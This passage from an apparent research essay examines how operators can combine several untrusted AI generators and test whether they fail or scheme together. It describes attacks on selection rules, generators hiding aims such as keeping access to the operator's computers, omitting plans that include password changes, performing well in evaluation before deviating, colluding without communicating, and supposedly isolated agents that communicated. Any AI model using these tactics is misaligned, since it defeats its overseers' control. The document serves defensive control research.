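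The *minimum rule* gives each token the lowest probability that any copy assigns, then scales these probabilities up to add to one. Averaging the predictions isn't enough, because if one of two copies makes a harmful token 101 times as likely as the base model does and the other leaves it unchanged, the average still makes it 51 times as likely.

In one test, two sources taught the model Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a joke. One also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling on whole answers abstained on all 64 requests. A model trained with the minimum rule kept the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either prefix.

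However, scaling up has the same weakness as unlimited rounds. Suppose a hostile copy puts all its probability on one token, and an honest copy gives that token 1%. Every other token has a minimum of zero, so scaling up makes that token certain. By repeating this for each token, the hostile copy could produce any text to which the honest copy gives a probability above zero.

Narang and colleagues have a second rule that resists this attack better. If every copy moves a token's probability in the same direction from the base model's, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise, it keeps the base model's probability. Whatever the hostile copy does, the result before scaling lies between the base model's probability and the honest copy's. However, the operator has to trust the base model.

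This rule was tested on subliminal learning, using number sequences that carried a hidden preference for pandas in one source and for eagles in the other. The joke still appeared in 86% of the final model's answers, while the model's combined preference for the two animals was only about half a percentage point above the base model's.

Requiring unanimity excludes anything useful that even one source doesn't teach. When only three of four sources taught the joke, the minimum rule produced it in none of 128 answers. A *quorum rule*, which uses the third-highest of the four probabilities, produced it in 104. But a quorum rule also allows harmful content that enough sources share. In another test with a quorum of three, bad medical advice appeared in one of 80 answers when one source taught it, 13 when two did, and 36 when three did.

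The minimum rule can also lose content that the sources share but word differently. When one source introduced the joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the rule kept the joke in only five of 128 answers. Letting continuations with similar meanings support each other raised the count to 111. These tests used simple habits, and Narang and colleagues did not test sources designed to exploit a known rule.

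### Competition for the operator's choice

The rules so far take the generators' proposals as given, but a generator that wants the operator to choose its plan may propose something different when it has rivals. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) extends Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model of delegated search to several agents. Each agent has a fixed set of options and proposes one, and the principal takes the proposal it values most. The winning agent receives its own value for the chosen option, and the others get nothing.

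Suppose generator A has plans that would save the operator £10 million, £9 million and £3 million, and prefers the ones that save less. Alone, it would propose the £3 million plan. If generator B has a plan that saves £8 million, A has to beat it, so A proposes the £9 million plan.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when the agents know one another's options, the principal gets an option at least as good as the second-best agent's best one. If the winning plan saved less than £8 million, either A or B would have lost and received nothing. That agent could have won by proposing its best plan, so this outcome can't be an equilibrium. Unlike in the version with one agent, the principal needs no threshold and doesn't have to know how the options' values are distributed.

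Competition works well when the agents have similarly good options. With five agents that each have 20 options, all with values uniform between 0 and 1, the principal's expected loss compared with seeing all 100 options is at most 0.03. Competition works badly when one agent has much better options than the rest. If B's best plan saved only £2 million, A could go back to proposing its £3 million plan. Weak honest generators therefore do little to make a capable one propose better plans.

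The result also depends on what the agents know. An agent that knows only the distribution of its rivals' options may prefer a small chance of winning with its favourite plan to a large chance of winning with one it barely values. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases in which every agent proposes the option worst for the principal. With five agents, 1,000 options each and values between 0 and 1, the principal can lose more than 0.95 under any rule, unless it knows the distribution. Their more favourable result for this setting assumes similar agents whose interests are unrelated to the principal's.

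Examining each proposal may also take a long computation. In an extension, the principal examines only some of the proposals, and the guarantee weakens as the principal examines fewer.

As with a single agent, the guarantee covers only what the principal can measure, so a plan from T still wins if it has the highest score. The model also assumes that a losing agent gets nothing, but a hostile generator might still benefit if another generator wins with a plan from T.

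### Alignment through competition

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that any of the AIs is honest. In its model, a user who must choose an action consults several AIs, each of which has relevant information and preferences about what the user does. The AIs first commit to rules for how they will converse, and the user observes these rules and responds optimally.

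The central assumption is that the AIs' biases roughly cancel. Formally, there are non-negative weights w_i, adding up to one, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U_i is the utility of AI i and u is the user's.

In their example, a doctor consults three AIs, each sponsored by a drug company that sells a different one of the three possible treatments. Each AI values the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. No AI shares the doctor's aims, but the average of their utilities is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The constant c absorbs the 0.1, and ε is zero.

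The first theorem covers cases where a perfectly aligned AI could tell the user the best action. In any equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with such an AI. To see why, suppose one of the AIs switches to giving this ideal advice. The user acts on it whichever AI provides it, so the outcome is the same for every possible switch. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, which means

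U_i(ideal advice) ≤ U_i(equilibrium) for every i.

The weighted average satisfies the same inequality, and it differs from the user's utility, apart from the constant, by at most ε on each side. Therefore

u(equilibrium) ≥ u(ideal advice) − 2ε.

A second theorem allows the ideal advice to be only approximately informative, but it adds error terms and some restrictions on how the user behaves. In a third version, the user evaluates all the AIs and consults only the best one. The 2ε bound holds there even if no AI could reveal the best action, because the user would choose an AI that offered better advice than its rivals.

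Collina and colleagues tested whether biases cancel in practice. They gave a language model 100 rewordings of one prompt and had it rate 1,000 ethical scenarios with each. The best weighted combination of its ratings had about 52% less squared error against the target ratings than the best single rewording. When the targets were real people's film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. The improvement on films depended on the weights, since a plain average did worse than the best single rewording.

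This supports the assumption for ordinary disagreements. But the theorem requires the combination to be close for every action and state, whereas the experiments measured average error. A combination could match people on nearly all films or plans and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

They also computed equilibria for small artificial games with up to six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI often helped considerably. Real developers may not reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which analyses a single misaligned adviser, also cautions that broad claims about equilibria with several advisers are delicate. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users. One of its conditions reverses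 the original assumption by requiring each provider's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities.

Biases don't cancel if all the AIs share them. If every generator is biased toward keeping access to the operator's computers, every weighted average of their aims includes that bias. One honest generator would satisfy the assumption exactly, because the average could put all the weight on it. The operator still couldn't rely on the theorem, because it requires the user to know in advance how each AI will behave, and testing can't establish that for an untrusted generator. In the third version, a generator could win the contract by giving excellent advice during the evaluation, and afterwards the operator would have no rival proposals to compare with that generator's plans.

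## Whether different AI generators are independent

Combining generators helps only if they are unlikely to all be compromised, meaning that they secretly pursue a hostile aim. Suppose an operator uses three generators, each with a 10% chance of being compromised. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But suppose each generator's risk is still 10%, and half of it comes from a shared source that would compromise all three, such as tampered training data that all three developers used. The chance that all three are compromised is then at least 5%, fifty times the chance if the risks were independent.

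More generators don't solve this problem. If each one's total risk stays at 10%, the chance that all of them are compromised is:

| Number of generators | Independent risks | 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

The second generator roughly halves the risk, and the rest hardly reduce it further. A rule can also fail when most of the generators are safe. In the earlier consensus-sampling example with five generators, the chance of getting a plan from T would rise from about 0.13% to about 33% if a second generator were hostile and the operator still assumed that four were safe.

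Spare parts protect a machine when parts wear out separately, but not when they all have the same design fault, a problem engineers call *common-cause failure*. As Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, nuclear plants therefore commonly use protection channels of different designs, any of which can shut the plant down.

### Programs written separately

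The corresponding method in software is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the classic test of whether such versions fail independently, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested version.

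Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed on the same input twice.

The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and versions from different universities also failed together. Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

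Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen independently, the chance that both their versions fail on a random input is

average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

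The first term on the right is the chance of joint failure under independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

For example, suppose the average version fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together on 0.01% of them. If instead half of all programmers get each of 2% of the inputs wrong and nobody fails on the rest, two versions fail together on 0.5%, fifty times as many. On inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, a vote among more versions is more likely to be wrong than a vote among fewer.

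This result assumes that both programmers come from the same population. With two different methods, A and B, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). This can be lower than under independence if the inputs hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that this is theoretically possible.

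### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment. They said it used a casual programming process, had too little diversity and tested the versions inadequately. They also said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although the inputs in that experiment may have been chosen to be difficult. They found no evidence that the critics had ever tested for independence. A later NASA-led study tested 20 versions from four universities for independence and also found dependence.

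Both sides could agree that voting helps. In Knight and Leveson's own data, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% for single versions to 0.004% for groups of three. Predicting how much it will help in a new case is harder. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement on its size.

AI has made it much easier to repeat the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents running 23 models and asked each for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, these 48 versions failed together 429 times. If their failures were independent, about 115 would be expected.

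The main fault was a mistake in geometry. Many versions checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst groups failed 419 times, and the averages imply that nearly all the groups that failed at all failed about that often. Voting removed mistakes that only one member of a group made, including those of a version that had failed 10,469 times, but not mistakes that two members shared.

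### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

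Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models also agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture, each of which added about seven or eight percentage points in the larger set of models. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models will agree often even if they are independent, since both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore used a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

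(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, if two models would agree on 80% of questions by chance but agree on 90%, they score 0.5. To avoid counting copies of the same system, Goel and colleagues averaged each model's similarity to models of roughly equal accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher average scores, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

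They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled the judges, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. An operator who asks a second AI to review the first one's plans may therefore get less scrutiny than expected.

Similar errors quickly reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose n equally accurate models each estimate a number, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. Their average is only as accurate as the average of

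n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, for the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

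A verifier can find some of the right answers that a vote misses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so an operator who could recognize a right answer would have found one almost every time.

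### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Even if every pair of generators looks independent, the whole group may not be. Suppose generator A fails when one coin lands heads, and generator B fails when a second coin lands heads. If generator C fails whenever the two coins match, every pair is independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent generators would. If C instead fails whenever the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the three never all fail together.

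Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.3% of problems. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

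Multiple-choice tests can also understate joint failures, because with enough models at least one is likely to pick the right answer by chance. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without answer choices, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. The operator should therefore measure how often all the generators fail together on tasks like the real one.

### Similar ideas and similar style

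Different models may also propose similar answers when there is no single right one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They measured similarity with another model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models from different developers used the same phrases to describe a phone case.

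Almost any two answers to the same request look similar when the baseline is answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study collected human answers, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have been more varied.

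Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, though many less common ideas also appeared. They found that changes to the prompt reliably increased variety. An operator who asks 15 honest generators for a plan may similarly get one popular approach and a few rare ones. A random draw from the merged pool would usually return the popular approach, so merging would do little to reduce any risk specific to that approach.

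### Shared mistakes do not prove shared aims

Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without sharing a hidden purpose, so shared mistakes are weak evidence of a common aim. Similar style is even weaker evidence, since it can come from reading the same books or websites.

Generators whose errors look independent can still share an aim. Two generators might make quite different mistakes in mathematics and law but both aim to keep access to the operator's computers, so both would leave out every plan that includes a password change. A hostile generator also has no reason to give unusual answers on a public test, so its test results may be almost useless for detecting its aims.

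High similarity is still some reason to doubt that two generators are independent, because it may come from a shared source that could also have passed an aim to both. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public explanation. An operator who had counted these models as independent because they came from different companies would have reason to reconsider.

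Generators with different aims may also prefer the same plans, because access to the operator's computers is useful for many purposes. If two generators had unrelated targets, each containing 1,024 of the 2^20 admissible plans, the targets would share one plan on average, but if both targets consist of the plans that preserve this access, they share all 1,024.

Generators with independent aims can therefore make similar proposals. Two honest generators that write similar plans may be easier to combine, since consensus sampling abstains less often when their proposals overlap. The operator mainly needs the generators not to share hostile aims or harmful mistakes.

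### Which differences matter most

An operator can vary generators in several ways. The table orders them roughly by how much they change:

| What differs | What the generators may still share |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The entire model, including any aim built into it |
| Prompt | The same model and built-in aim |
| Later training data | The base model and everything it learned |
| Base model | The developer's staff, data and training methods |
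| Developer | Public data, outputs copied from other models, common tests |
| Method, such as a symbolic planner | The specification, the verifier and the people who wrote them |

The best direct comparison of the smaller changes comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they calculated for programs that fail independently.

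When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. When all five used one kind of prompt, it achieved 42%, almost the same as with mixed prompts. Even a prompt asking for unconventional solutions made hardly any difference. Using a single programming language gave 37%, so varying the language helped a little. These figures don't measure hidden aims, but a new prompt or seed is unlikely to remove an aim the model already has.

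Generators that start from the same base model may not be fully independent, even if their training data differs. If one then trains on another's outputs, it may also acquire unwanted traits, as experiments on subliminal learning showed.

Using generators from different developers protects against a dishonest employee or a break-in at one company. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different developer names are weak evidence that generators are independent, because developers train on overlapping public data, adapt common base models and use the same tests.

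How independent two models' errors are may depend more on differences in capability than on who developed them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared the errors of AI judges choosing the better of two answers. The error correlation between leading models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Between leading models and openly available ones, which were generally less accurate, it was 0.07. But adding less accurate judges didn't always improve the majority vote, so an operator may have to accept less capable models to get more independence.

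A symbolic planner, which searches through possible actions using rules that people wrote, differs from a language model much more fundamentally. It doesn't learn an aim from text, and problems that are hard for it may be easy for a language model. In Littlewood and Miller's theory, this kind of difference could make joint failures rarer than if the two systems failed independently. But if the specification mistakenly omits a harm, both systems can produce plans that cause it. And if the same untrusted AI wrote the planner's code, the planner may not be a separate source.

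### Using a second source to expose tampering

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case of untrustworthy software in 1984. A *compiler* turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. An attacker can alter a compiler so that it secretly adds a back door to certain programs and adds the same changes to any new copy of itself that it compiles. The compiler's source code can then be clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the back door. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, recounts how Thompson used this trick to log in to a victim's system without a password. The victim didn't notice even after inspecting the compiled programs, because the compiler had also altered the inspection tool.

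Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a defence that uses a second compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, which gives a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

Different compilers produce different machine code, so the file from the first step won't match the suspect compiler, but it should do what the source code specifies. So when it compiles that source in the second step, it should produce exactly the file that a clean copy of the suspect compiler would. If the two files differ, and the builders followed the same procedure each time, someone may have tampered with the suspect compiler.

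The second compiler only has to be free of hidden changes that would affect this particular test. It can have bugs, or even other hidden changes. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder if the compilers have different origins.

The method works because the source code and the build procedure determine exactly one correct file. A plan for running a power grid has no single correct version, and two honest generators will usually propose different plans, so disagreement is not evidence of tampering. Comparing outputs is useful again if the operator can ask for a unique result, such as a canonical solution or the output of a fixed calculation. One honest source is then enough to expose a false answer, though the operator may still have to find out which source was wrong.

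### Deliberate coordination

So far, the generators have failed together because of their common origins, but they might also cooperate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another, so an operator should test isolation before relying on it.

Hostile generators may not need to communicate to defeat a rule that accepts a plan only if two generators both propose it. Two honest lists of 100 plans almost never overlap, but if two hostile generators each draw 100 plans from the same set T of 1,024, their lists share about ten. The rule would then abstain on honest pairs and almost always accept a plan from the hostile pair.

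If T were much larger, the two hostile generators could both list the plans in T that come first alphabetically. Copies of one model might choose the same rule without communicating, because they reason in the same way. Goel and colleagues note that similarity between models could help agents cooperate but also scheme together.

The operator could make this harder by giving each generator the same task with the options labelled and ordered differently, then translating the answers back to the original labels. A rule based on alphabetical order would no longer lead the generators to the same plan. They might still pick the same plan by using some other feature, such as lowest cost.

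Competition between generators also fails when they share an aim. A win by any of them serves that aim, so each can offer the operator the least that the rules allow.

### Testing independence before relying on it

For ordinary mistakes, the operator can run all the generators on tasks with known answers and count how often they fail the same task. Nogueira and colleagues give a simple baseline. If failures are independent, and one generator fails F₁ of N tasks while another fails F₂, both should fail about F₁ × F₂/N of the same tasks. Two generators that each fail 20 of 400 tasks should share about one failure. If they share 12, the operator shouldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate the risk that both fail.

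The tests should include unusual cases. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, failures overlapped even more on inputs at the limits of what a program had to handle, such as the largest permitted size. Generators that seem independent in routine use might therefore fail together in an emergency.

Showing that joint failures are rare takes many tests. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests would be about 5%. Seeing none therefore supports an upper limit of about 1%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no joint failures. Either result applies only to tasks like those tested.

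To judge whether generators share a hidden aim, the operator can first ask for records of each generator's base model, its training data and the people who had access to the generator. The operator can then partly check these records against the generators' outputs, since nearly identical errors may reveal an undisclosed connection.

The operator can also compare the generators' candidate pools. If one generator never proposes a password change but an honest generator does, the operator could detect the omission by checking for password changes or using a program to search for differences. If both generators omitted password changes, the comparison would not reveal the omission.

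Researchers could also extend the test proposed earlier, which uses a single model with a known aim, to a group of generators. They could vary how many generators have the aim, and whether those generators share a base model or can communicate. This would show how well the selection rule works when a given number of generators are compromised, but not how likely real generators are to be compromised together.

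The operator has to estimate that probability by judgement, considering possible shared causes. Thousands of clean tests could not justify a figure of one in 1,000 for three generators, because all three could have acquired an aim from the same source that leads them to behave well throughout the tests.
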